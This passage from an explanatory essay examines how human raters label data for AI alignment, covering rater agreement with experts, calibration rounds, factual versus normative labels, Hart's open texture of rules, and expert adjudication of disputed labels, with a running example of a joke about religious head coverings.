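| Ouyang and colleagues | Agreement with researchers, quality of sensitive replies, range of topics | Detailed instructions and a shared chat room | 75% as a soft cutoff for hiring |
| Bai and colleagues | Quality and variety of their writing | Mostly their own intuitions | About 63% |

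Part of the difference between 77% and 63% may come from the tasks rather than from training. Stiennon's raters compared short summaries with a post in front of them, while Anthropic's raters judged open-ended conversations, some of them deliberately nasty, which may be harder to agree on.

The low agreement at Anthropic also did less damage than one might expect. The team hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Its core dataset had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Reward models trained on the raters' choices far outperformed plain language models on an alignment test the researchers had built earlier. This is possible because individual raters' quirks tend to cancel out over many comparisons, although errors that raters share do not.

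The data also came from fewer raters than the approach suggests. When the team first assessed its workers on Mechanical Turk, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. All were based in the United States, and the researchers kept working with those whose conversations impressed them. They also told raters that "lying isn't helpful". The designers therefore still influenced the labels, mainly by choosing the raters, but left most of the definitions to them.

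### How far crowdworkers are from experts

Neither company's figures compare lay raters with outside specialists. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. One question was how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions.

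The study used weighted κ, a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. A rater who chooses 4 when the expert chooses 5 is penalized much less than one who chooses 1. Agreement between crowdworkers and experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 depending on the question, with a median of 0.33. The experts agreed with each other more, with a median of 0.58, but were still far from unanimous.

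Crowdworkers also had trouble with questions that experts found easy. They agreed with experts only slightly more on questions where experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.67 for the language model that the researchers analysed most closely. Experts agreed well about whether a reply contained practical advice (0.77), which anyone can point to in the text, and poorly about whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

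Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on earlier research. Crowdworkers doing small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines, and most lay people write only moderately empathic messages when asked to comfort someone, so they may not recognise better ones. Training seems to help. In other research they cite, trained raters judging 15-minute conversations reached an α of 0.73, roughly as reliable as experts judging shorter written messages. However, that figure measures the trained raters' agreement with one another, not with experts.

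Ariel and Laban (2026) report a stronger result for lay raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They wanted to catch chatbots that comfort a user without answering the question. In one example, a frightened user who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply might acknowledge the fear and tell the user to file for unemployment benefits that day, while a bad one recommends taking time to process the news.

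Raters judge such replies with a "deletion test", in which they imagine removing every purely supportive sentence and ask whether the rest is still a complete answer. They also score how well the reply advances the user's goal and whether it deals with any hard constraint, such as an eligibility deadline.

Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies themselves. They then had two lay raters, hired through the research platform Prolific, score 191 of those replies after giving them a description of each score, worked examples and a comprehension check. The lay raters agreed with Ariel and Laban about as closely as the two agreed with each other. Weighted κ between the lay raters and Ariel and Laban was 0.89 for advancing the goal, 0.90 for handling constraints and 0.82 for the deletion test, compared with 0.91, 0.87 and 0.82 between Ariel and Laban on the same replies.

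Despite their high agreement, the authors and the lay raters produced different failure rates. By the authors' scores, the most capable group of models failed the deletion test on 4.2% of the relevant items in this subset. By the lay raters' scores, it failed on 8.3%, about twice the rate. The subset had only 96 such items across all the groups of models, so the difference may come from just one or two replies.

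The difference between a κ of 0.33 and one of 0.82 does not measure the effect of training, because the two studies used different tasks. Ariel and Laban's raters followed a procedure, while many of the crowdworkers had to estimate how a stranger would feel. Ariel and Laban also had only two raters, and the comparison used their average scores, which reduces the effect of individual errors. The standard these raters had to match came from the people who wrote the rubric, while the communication experts were mostly applying schemes that others had designed.

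A cleaner test would randomly assign lay raters to training or no training, then compare both groups with experts on the same contested items. Röttger and colleagues' experiment came closest to this random assignment, but it measured how well raters agreed with one another rather than with experts.

### A calibration procedure, round by round

Raters need a standard to be calibrated to, and the experts may not have one yet. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) therefore recommends that the experts first refine the criteria and their own training until they agree with one another well enough to serve as a baseline. A few raters then try the task. If their judgments differ too much from the experts', a language model can explain technical terms to them or point out weaknesses in the text they are judging. The project should hire more raters only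 when these few agree with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another.

A recent project on scientific peer review followed a similar order. Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Disagree*, wanted to identify contradictions between two reviews of the same paper. For each contradiction, a rater had to mark the conflicting passages and score the conflict as mild, moderate or strong. The training went as follows:

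1. Two experts with more than ten years' experience of scientific publishing separately labelled 75 pairs of reviews. They then met, discussed their differences and agreed on a set of reference labels.
2. Six doctoral students each labelled 25 pairs. They went through the results with the experts, looking for repeated errors in choosing passages, judging severity or following the guideline. The team revised the guideline and gave the students feedback.
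3. The students did two more rounds with new pairs.
4. From the third round on, most of the students matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions that the experts had found. A match required both the right passages and the right severity score.
5. The students labelled the full set of 800 pairs. The team kept checking for confusion and gave regular feedback, and the experts ruled on disagreements and uncertain cases.

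After these steps, κ for severity was 0.64. The students agreed most on pairs with no contradiction (0.81) or a strong one (0.72), and least on pairs with a mild one (0.47). Even after training, disagreement was greatest where a difference of tone turns into a conflict, and the head-covering joke is a similar borderline case.

These students were in the fourth or fifth year of machine learning PhDs and had reviewed papers themselves, so the result is a poor guide to what lay raters would achieve. They also needed 30 to 40 minutes for each pair. Because the team revised the guideline while it was correcting the students, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better instructions and how much from time spent with the experts.

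### What raters learn that the guideline leaves out

Klaus Krippendorff, the methodologist who devised α, warned that coders who train together come to share understandings that their written instructions do not contain. Their agreement is then higher than the instructions alone would produce. A second team that reuses the guideline without having had the same conversations might produce different labels.

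In one case from the peer-review project, one reviewer called a paper's evaluation "a good start", and another wrote that the experiments were "extensively evaluated". The guideline requires opposing sentiments and excludes mere differences in emphasis. Some raters leaned towards no contradiction, since both comments were positive. The final label was a mild contradiction, on the grounds that "a good start" implies that more work is needed. A student who was there for the ruling would know to mark the next such pair as mild, but a newcomer with only the guideline could reasonably mark it as no contradiction. Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues themselves, in discussing their models' errors, describe what appears to be the same pair as *not* a genuine contradiction.

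The instructions from Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no firm rules for trading one off against another. The researchers openly relied on raters to learn how to make those trade-offs "through practice and feedback". Discussion had similarly helped the researchers agree with one another. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of what they settled in those discussions may have reached the raters only through later corrections.

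Chat rooms can also lead raters to apply a rule that isn't in the written guideline. Suppose a rater asks whether a joke that believers tell one another about their head coverings counts as mockery, and a designer replies that it doesn't. Everyone in the chat now applies an exemption that isn't in the clause. The designers can fix this by adding the ruling to the guideline. OpenAI amended its InstructGPT instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent. If nobody adds the ruling, an outsider who reads the guideline will see a different rule from the one the raters used.

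The obvious check is to give the guidelines to people who weren't part of the original team. Ariel and Laban's lay raters passed a check of this kind. The newcomer to the project on mental health stigma, who marked more than twice as many items as the returning raters, may have failed one. Stiennon and colleagues looked for drift by repeating the same type of comparison in most batches, and found that raters' preferences stayed roughly constant. This kind of check inside a team would reveal a changing standard, but not one that everybody had misunderstood from the first day.

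A similar problem arises when designers use the same pool of raters to train a model and then to evaluate it. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the model can then score well by matching those raters' judgments, even if the judgments don't capture what the designers care about.

### Which experts the raters should match

Zeerak Waseem's 2016 study *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* compared amateurs recruited online with experts who were feminist and anti-racist activists. The amateurs were more likely to label posts as hate speech, though one might expect the opposite. Systems trained on the activists' labels also performed better. A company that trained amateurs to match these experts would probably mark fewer posts as hateful.

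The experts don't have to be the people with the most formal education. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Desmond Patton and colleagues compared how graduate students and local experts who knew the community labeled posts connected with gang-involved young people in Chicago. They concluded from the disagreements that this work needs people with that knowledge. A firm that judged expertise by academic credentials could wrongly use the students' answers as the gold labels and mark down the local experts for departing from them.

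Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but they saw a limit to their method. Where people disagree about how a model should behave, they wrote, it is probably inappropriate to use researchers' labels as the gold standard. They said people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour and be among the raters. Otherwise, a believer who finds the head-covering joke affectionate could fail the screening test for disagreeing with designers who have never worn the covering.

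## Factual criteria, moral verdicts and the discretion left to raters

Designers could try to avoid testing raters' moral views by asking them only about facts. Experts would decide in advance which features make an answer harmful. Raters would report which of those features are present, and a formula would turn their reports into a verdict. The believer and the designers could then report the same features even if they disagreed about the joke.

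The raters' reports would be feature labels, which record whether a factual feature is present. A violation label records whether an item broke a rule. If an apartment building bans large dogs, the two should coincide, since a dog breaks the rule exactly when it is large. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether they do. (They call the two kinds of label "descriptive" and "normative".)

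### Dress codes, school meals, dogs and comments

The researchers invented four codes, each with three forbidden features. An item breaks a code if it has any one of them.

| Code | Forbidden features | How much more often feature labels led to "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 points |
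| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative comments about religion, race or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

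For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item in each condition. In the feature condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then computed each worker's verdict, counting any "yes" as a violation. In the violation condition, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer.

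The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. When the verdicts differed, the computed ones were usually harsher than the direct ones.

The formula didn't create this gap by itself. Given the same photographs and comments, people marked 11 of the 12 forbidden features less often when they were also judging whether there was a violation.

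The gap was widest for disputed items. The two conditions produced significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of all meals, and on 63% of the meals whose computed verdicts had split people by at least 20%. For comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%. That is no more than luck could produce, since a test at the usual 5% threshold can flag up to one item in 20 when nothing is going on. Comments are the closest of the four settings to hate speech, and there the evidence is a small average shift, not a set of comments that people clearly judged differently. (With 20 people per condition, the test would also miss all but large gaps.)

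People in the feature condition might have lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means something different in an office than at a party. The researchers therefore gave a third group the feature questions with a sentence about the setting. On average, the gap remained for all four codes. For comments, the added context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. Neither the order of the verdict and feature questions nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a significant difference.

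Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because wrongly finding one may harm another person, whereas wrongly describing an item is only a factual mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and the results fit it imperfectly. Fear of wronging someone should matter more for a person's clothes or comments than for a plate of food, yet the gap was larger for food, perhaps because the meal features were vaguer.

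### What classifiers learned from the labels

The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, treating the violation labels as correct. For all four codes, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged more violations where people had found none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5% and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, although results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

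Accuracy here depends on which labels count as correct. A classifier trained on violation labels has an advantage when it is also tested on them, and the ranking would probably have been reversed if the test had used the computed verdicts instead. Balagopalan and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that such systems are supposed to reproduce people's judgments. They also point out that juries don't usually report their findings of fact before giving a verdict. But a school that wanted its sugar limit enforced strictly could reply that the lenient labels were wrong.

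The experiment was quite different from a trained rater's work. The codes were toy rules that left words such as "large" undefined, the raters had no calibration, and no expert labelled anything. A guideline that defined a large dog by weight might close much of the gap. The researchers also picked items that could arguably have at least one forbidden feature, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary content.

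### The formula that combines the answers

Even if raters reported every feature reliably, somebody would have to decide how the features add up to "harmful". Suppose a rubric has three criteria, and raters find each of them in 20% of answers, independently of the other two. If one criterion is enough, 49% of the answers count as harmful (1 − 0.8³). If it takes two, the figure is about 10%, and if it takes all three, it is under 1%. The raters' reports are the same in each case, so whoever writes the rubric makes part of the moral verdict by setting the threshold.

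Designers have made this decision in different ways. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) describes an earlier dataset that drew 11 definitions of hate speech from Canadian law and various conduct policies, and counted a post as a violation if it breached any one of them. The study itself uses the laws of three countries and keeps a separate verdict for each.

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, based their scheme on a European Union decision that obliges member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Raters said whether a post targeted such a group and whether it incited hatred or violence, and the post counted as punishable only if both were true. One of their examples, a call for left-wingers to be shot, incites violence but isn't punishable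 under the scheme because the decision doesn't cover groups defined by political views.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe 23 rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's research chatbot, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters tried to make the chatbot break one rule at a time and then said whether it had. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgments for every rule. When they trained the chatbot, they put the rule scores on a common scale, averaged them, and added the average to a score for how much people preferred the response. The rule against threats therefore had the same formal weight as the rule against pretending to have a body. Few people would think the two equally serious, but the raters had no say in the weights.

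### Which questions raters can answer consistently

Splitting a verdict into specific rules helps raters agree. In a test of the chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues had two raters judge each of 1,078 conversations against the specific harm rules and against one general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. But the specific rules missed harms in at least 19 of 566 conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule.

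Zufall and colleagues compared lay raters with a standard from outside the project, the judgments of German prosecutors. In a pilot, the prosecutors used their legal training to judge 156 invented posts and agreed well with one another. Lay raters who had only the text of the statute agreed very poorly, while those who answered the separate questions agreed better, both with one another and with the prosecutors.

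This is consistent with the experiment with dogs and meals. Balagopalan and colleagues found that feature labels don't reproduce the verdicts lay people reach on their own, while Zufall and colleagues found that they come closer to the verdicts of experts. A formula can move raters' labels towards the experts' verdict and away from the one the raters would have given themselves.

But splitting the verdict didn't help equally with every question. When two lay raters labelled the main dataset of 1,000 posts, their κ was 0.56 for whether a post incited violence and only 0.11 for whether it incited hatred. On a sample of 101 posts that a lawyer also labelled, the two raters' agreement with her was 0.64 and 0.74 for violence, but 0.39 and 0.00 for hatred. Agreement on hatred was low even though the manual defined inciting hatred, using German case law. A few posts could change the figures for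 the lawyer's small sample a lot, but the lay raters' agreement with each other on the full dataset shows the same pattern.

Sparrow's raters likewise agreed poorly about microaggressions, which the rule defines as statements that "in subtle ways communicate some sort of bias" against historically marginalised groups. They disagreed even though they had completed five to ten practice tasks with explanations of the expert's choice, and the researchers used only data from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

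### Hart on the limits of rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered an explanation for this kind of disagreement in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this feature of rules open texture. General words have plain cases on which everyone agrees, and borderline cases that share only some features of the plain ones.

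In a borderline case, the person applying the rule has discretion. She must decide whether the toy car is enough like a real one in the ways that matter. Her answer can be reasonable and still be, in Hart's phrase, "in effect a choice".

More careful drafting can reduce this discretion but not remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't fully settled what they want. People who banned vehicles for the sake of peace and quiet had decided that quiet mattered more than driving through the park, but not whether it mattered more than children's fun, because they hadn't thought of toy cars. Rules for interpreting rules don't remove the discretion either, since they also contain general words. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies the same two limits to people who try to specify in advance how an AI system should behave.

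Hart also describes a tempting solution, formalism, in which lawmakers pick a few features of the plain cases and apply the rule to anything that has them, whatever else is true of it. That makes the rule predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they involve. A checklist of factual criteria for "harmful" carries the same risk.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous debate of 1958, thought that even this account overstated how much words can settle. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used a counterexample to argue that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. He imagined a working army truck set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for. If Fuller is right, raters need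 to know the purpose of a guideline even when its words seem clear.

Hart thought some conduct was much easier to govern by rule than other conduct. A rule against killing works because very few circumstances change how people regard a killing, and lawmakers can list most of them as exceptions. Careless behaviour varies too much for that, so the law uses a loose standard such as "reasonable care" and leaves the details to the courts. Incitement to violence seems closer to killing, while inciting hatred and microaggressions seem closer to carelessness, and raters in the two projects agreed more about the first than about the other two. A company should expect reliable answers from raters about threats but unreliable ones about subtle insults, however long it spends wording the guidelines.

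### Measuring discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much room raters have and how they use it. They took 21 short principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project on drawing up principles for chatbots with the public. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, say which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. Every pair of answers falls into one of three cases:

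- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. The rater has no discretion.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other. The rater has to decide which principles matter more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer. The rater can choose on any grounds at all.

Two principles would probably conflict in the choice between the head-covering joke and a polite refusal, since "be helpful" favours giving the user something funny and a principle about respecting other cultures may favour the refusal.

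The researchers call a rater's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus:

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices where there is a consensus

A principle's "supremacy" over another is the percentage of conflicts between the two in which raters side with it. If "be helpful" and "reject cruelty" conflict in 40 pairs and the rater sides with "reject cruelty" in 30, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 75%. These percentages are then combined into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games.

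They applied the measures to two public datasets of human preferences: the harmlessness data from Anthropic's early assistant, whose raters had largely followed their own intuitions, and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Human choices went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the general preferences of the PKU data. When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to free speech, obedience and helpfulness, though no principle prevailed in every conflict.

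The 28.9% is best read as the rate at which Anthropic's raters departed from one list of principles as GPT-4o interpreted it, and "arbitrary" is too strong a word for that. Nobody had shown the raters these principles, so they could hardly have been breaking them. A rater who went against the list may have been careless, had a good reason that the list left out, or interpreted a principle differently from GPT-4o. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, its arbitrariness was below 1%, which mainly shows that its ratings match its own reading of the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" can take discretion.

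Their analysis of the principles is more useful to someone writing a guideline. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but probably creates more conflicts, while narrowing them reduces conflict but may leave more pairs without guidance. Raters still make part of the decision either way.

The way raters use their discretion may not carry over to the finished chatbot, either. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on Anthropic's data, which ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The two chatbots they then trained with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently, slightly more than before the training.

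### The moral words in the clause

The invented clause, "mocks a protected group for a religious practice", is partly a factual test. A rater can see that the joke is about members of a certain religion. Choosing which groups to protect is a moral decision, but the guideline's writers can make it in advance by listing them. Whether people wear the covering for religious reasons is also largely a matter of fact, although some believers may call it a duty and others a custom.

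"Mocks" is different because it both describes a remark and criticises it. Everyone can agree that the joke invites people to laugh about believers who are slow to leave the house. Saying that it *mocks* them adds that the laughter is at their expense and shows them too little respect. People who disagree about the joke disagree about this added judgment, and no further fact about the joke's wording will settle it.

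The phrase "for a religious practice" also requires judgment, mainly about the word "for". The joke could be ridiculing believers for covering their heads, or for being slow in the mornings, with the covering as the excuse. A rater has to decide what the joke ridicules believers for, if it ridicules them at all.

Suppose the experts replace the clause with three factual questions: whether the answer mentions a group on the list, whether it mentions something the group does for religious reasons, and whether it invites laughter. If all three are true, the answer is rated harmful. This is a small example of what Hart calls formalism. Raters would probably agree almost every time, and the head-covering joke would be rated harmful. So would a believer's joke about her own fasting, and a children's story in which a family burns a festival dinner. A contemptuous remark about the covering would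 not be rated harmful if it wasn't meant to be funny.

The experts could add a fourth question about whether the answer shows the practice in a negative light. That would spare the festival dinner, but "negative" raises the same difficulty as "mocks". (The forum code that Balagopalan and colleagues used has "negative comments" about religion among its factual features.)

Another option is to keep the word "mocks" and tell raters how broadly to read it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with language models as the judges. Five models judged whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers then gave the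 models instructions based on how courts read statutes, such as to read a rule narrowly or broadly. Most of these instructions reduced disagreement, though how much depended on the rule.

Without instructions, the models generally read rules broadly, but most of them read a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions more narrowly. He and colleagues did not test people, who may have different habits. Still, a human rater also has to interpret "mocks", whether or not anyone tells her how. She would probably let the head-covering joke through if told to read the word narrowly, and rate the joke harmful if told to read it broadly. Choosing the instruction would settle the moral question just as revising the clause would.

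## Expert adjudication of disagreements

Some raters will read "mocks" narrowly and others broadly, so the head-covering joke will sometimes get conflicting labels. A firm that wants one label per item needs a rule for these conflicts, and the rule usually has several steps:

1. Two or three raters label the joke separately.
2. The firm compares their labels. If they match, the joke goes into the dataset and no expert sees it.
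3. If they differ, the firm tries something cheap first. It can add another rater, count votes or ask the raters to look again.
4. If that fails, an expert or senior rater rules on the joke, and her label replaces the earlier ones.

The designers decide how much raters must disagree before a case goes to an expert, and this threshold determines which moral disputes the expert sees.

### Two protocols from 2026

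In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tutors harm learning, for instance by doing students' thinking for them. They generated questions and conversations meant to elicit such harms, then had people check that each item posed the intended risk. In the last round of checks, three paid workers labelled each of 3,600 items "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". If at least two workers chose the same label, the item received that label. A senior researcher decided only the 152 items (4.2%) on which all three labels differed.

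The three workers could all give different labels only if one answered "yes", one "no" and one "unsure". A two-to-one split was settled by majority and never reached the senior researcher. In one example, a student asks the tutor to check her reasoning. Two workers thought this didn't pose the assigned risk and one thought it did, so the final label was "not aligned". Without the "unsure" option, every item would have had a majority and none would have gone to the senior researcher.

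The same project gave more weight to dissent from undergraduates than from paid workers, who could not delay a label alone. In an earlier round, two undergraduates labelled each item, and any disagreement between them led to a discussion and, if necessary, a ruling.

In *EVENT5Ws* (Sharma, Samal and colleagues, 2026), three students read 10,000 Indian news reports and marked what the main event was, where and when it happened, who was involved and why it happened. A student who disagreed with the other two was given a second chance.

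| Labels from the three raters | Hazra and colleagues (paid workers) | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | The label stands | The label stands |
| Two agree | The majority's label stands | The third rater sees the other labels and tries again; an expert rules if she still differs |
| All differ | A senior researcher rules | All three try again until at least two agree |

At first, all three students gave the same answer to "who" in 87.1% of reports, but to "why" in only 44.2%. Across the five questions, there were about 16,700 disputed answers. Two experts eventually settled 655 reports. These contained at most 3,275 disputed answers, five per report, so the students must have resolved at least four in five disputes by changing their labels.

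Most of these changes may well have been improvements. A student who marked the city where a minister gave a press conference, and then sees that two others marked the city where the bridge collapsed, can reread the report and find her mistake. But a student who is tired, or who assumes that two people are more likely to be right than one, would also change her label, and the final labels don't show why she changed it.

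This second look would work differently for the joke, because a rater who called it harmless would learn only that two colleagues disagreed with her, and nothing new about the joke itself. She may think of an interpretation she had missed, or she may simply defer to them. If she defers, the dataset will record a disagreement about values as a corrected error.

### What happens to a minority view

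A majority vote removes the dissenting label from the final dataset unless the designers publish the individual votes. The label is lost whether the dissenter was careless or was the only one of the three raters who wears a head covering. Adding raters makes a view that is rare among the people the firm hires even less likely to win the vote. If one rater in five would call the joke harmful, panels of three will call it harmful about 10% of the time, and panels of 15 less than 1% of the time.

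The final label may not be one that most raters chose. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes a Reddit comment from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Two of the comment's five raters included "approval" among their tags, and no other tag was chosen more than once. The dataset kept any tag with at least two votes, so the comment's final label is "approval", though three raters hadn't chosen it.

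An expert who settles a disagreement can side with one rater against two. She can also choose an answer that no rater gave, as the rules of Sharma and colleagues explicitly allow. But her ruling still replaces several labels with one, and she can uphold a minority view only if the disagreement reaches her.

### Training and the expert's caseload

Training can stop dissent from reaching the expert at all. In an invented example, three independent raters label 100 contested jokes, and the firm sends every split vote to an expert. Each rater departs from the guideline's answer with probability p. The chance of a split is then

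1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

If p is 0.4, the raters split on about 72 of the 100 jokes. If gold items, corrections and the risk of dismissal bring p down to 0.05, the expert sees only about 14 contested jokes, even though the raters' own views may not have changed.

The expert's queue also contains disagreements caused by raters' slips. Suppose the 100 contested jokes belong to a batch of 1,000, and each rater has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong button on each of the 900 clear items.

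| Invented batch of 1,000 items | Before training (p = 0.4) | After training (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Contested items sent to the expert | 72 | 14 |
| Clear items sent because of slips | 128 | 128 |
| Contested share of the expert's cases | 36% | 10% |

Contested items make up 10% of the whole batch. After training, then, a split vote finds them no better than a random draw would. (Training would probably reduce slips as well. That would shorten the queue, but it wouldn't bring back the missing 58 jokes.)

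Real raters don't fit this calculation exactly. If some jokes provoke more dissent than others around the same average of 0.4, fewer than 72 will split. Raters from similar backgrounds also tend to dissent together. Even so, the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests an effect of this kind. When three raters split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the expected share of split votes is 1.5 × (1 − average agreement). The groups rated the same posts, and average agreement was 73.9% in the own-view group and 93.7% in the group with the detailed guideline. Three people drawn at random from the own-view group would therefore split on about 39 of every 100 posts, and three from the detailed-guideline group on about nine.

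A low rate of escalation is therefore hard to interpret. The 4.2% rate in the tutoring project depends on how clear the items were, but also on the voting rule and on the requirement that workers match at least 80% of the gold labels in a pilot before starting.

### Whether experts agree with one another

A ruling is easier to defend if another competent expert would have made the same one. Some of the best evidence on whether experts agree comes from medicine, because several specialists can read the same scan or recording.

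In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists independently assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of eight two-hour recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the 1,920 segments, and κ between any two of them was 0.68 to 0.71. The disagreement rate is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary night's sleep, because the recordings included changes between stages, which are known to be difficult to label, and half came from patients with Parkinson's disease.

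The technologists then met to discuss 30 disputed cases. They had no time limit and could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. The decisions often differed from what a vote would have produced (κ = 0.54). One technologist's original labels matched the group's decisions no better than chance (κ = 0.02).

Some of the disagreements had mundane causes. The technologists had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same brain wave looked larger to one than to another. Some had read a recording more than once and learned the patient's patterns, while others had read it only once. Adjudication suits disagreements like these because a second look can remove them.

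Schaekermann and colleagues also describe work by Krause and colleagues on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. When specialists discussed the photographs in person, they had substantially higher recall (the share of real cases found) than when researchers took a majority vote. The case for adjudication is about as strong here as anywhere, because a specialist who spots a tiny haemorrhage can point it out to two colleagues who missed it and would otherwise have outvoted her.

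It's much less clear that this applies to the joke. The retinal disagreement is about something in the eye, so a further examination or the course of the disease may show who was right, but no later examination will show whether the joke was harmful in the sense that raters dispute.

Sleep staging is somewhere in between. The sleep researcher Thomas Penzel and colleagues have argued that the true stage is unknown and that experts can only approximate it by combining their opinions. Thirty seconds of sleep may include two stages, or the brain may be partway from one to the other, but the technologist must still choose one label. Unanimity on the 30 cases therefore shows that experts can agree on an answer, but it doesn't show that each case had a single correct one.

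Schaekermann and colleagues summarise an older theory that separates expert disagreements caused by gaps in information from "structural" ones, in which experts start from different principles or define the problem differently. An adjudicator can settle the first kind by supplying the missing information, but to settle a structural dispute she has to choose a principle.

Disputes about harm can involve both. An expert may know that an innocent-looking phrase is a slur, or that a particular head covering is a religious duty and not a fashion. A rater who learns this may change her mind for a good reason. But the dispute over the head-covering joke is structural, and knowing more about head coverings won't settle it.

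### Two kinds of expert, two rates of bias

Health experts disagree about harm too, and their profession seems to matter. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians and specialists in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health between groups) look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. The physicians and specialists used the same rubric, which the researchers had developed with help from both professions.

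Physicians reported bias 7.8% of the time and health equity experts 22.0% of the time on a set of 240 answers, 140 to existing medical test questions and 100 to questions written to provoke bias. At those rates, a company would mark about 19 of the answers as biased if a physician decided and about 53 if a health equity expert did.

The rubric may have left room for this. It counts an answer as biased if, for example, it doesn't "sufficiently" explain causes of inequality that lie outside a person's control. Suppose an answer correctly says that people in one group tend to have their cancer diagnosed late, but omits that they have less access to testing. A physician may consider the answer accurate, while a health equity expert may object that it leaves patients to take the blame. Each rater has to decide how much explanation is sufficient, much as raters have to decide what counts as mocking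 under the invented clause.

The gap didn't appear on EquityMedQA, the study's larger collection of questions chosen to bring out bias, where the rates were close: 14.1% for physicians and 12.6% for health equity experts. Similar totals can still hide disagreement over which answers were biased. The professions differed again when they compared answers from Med-PaLM 2 and an older model to everyday health questions. Physicians found one answer less biased than the other in about 4% of pairs, and health equity experts did so in about 21%.

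The word "expert" in an adjudication rule doesn't specify which kind of expert decides. A company that chooses physicians also chooses a lower rate of bias on some kinds of question, perhaps unintentionally.

### When experts overrule a lay majority

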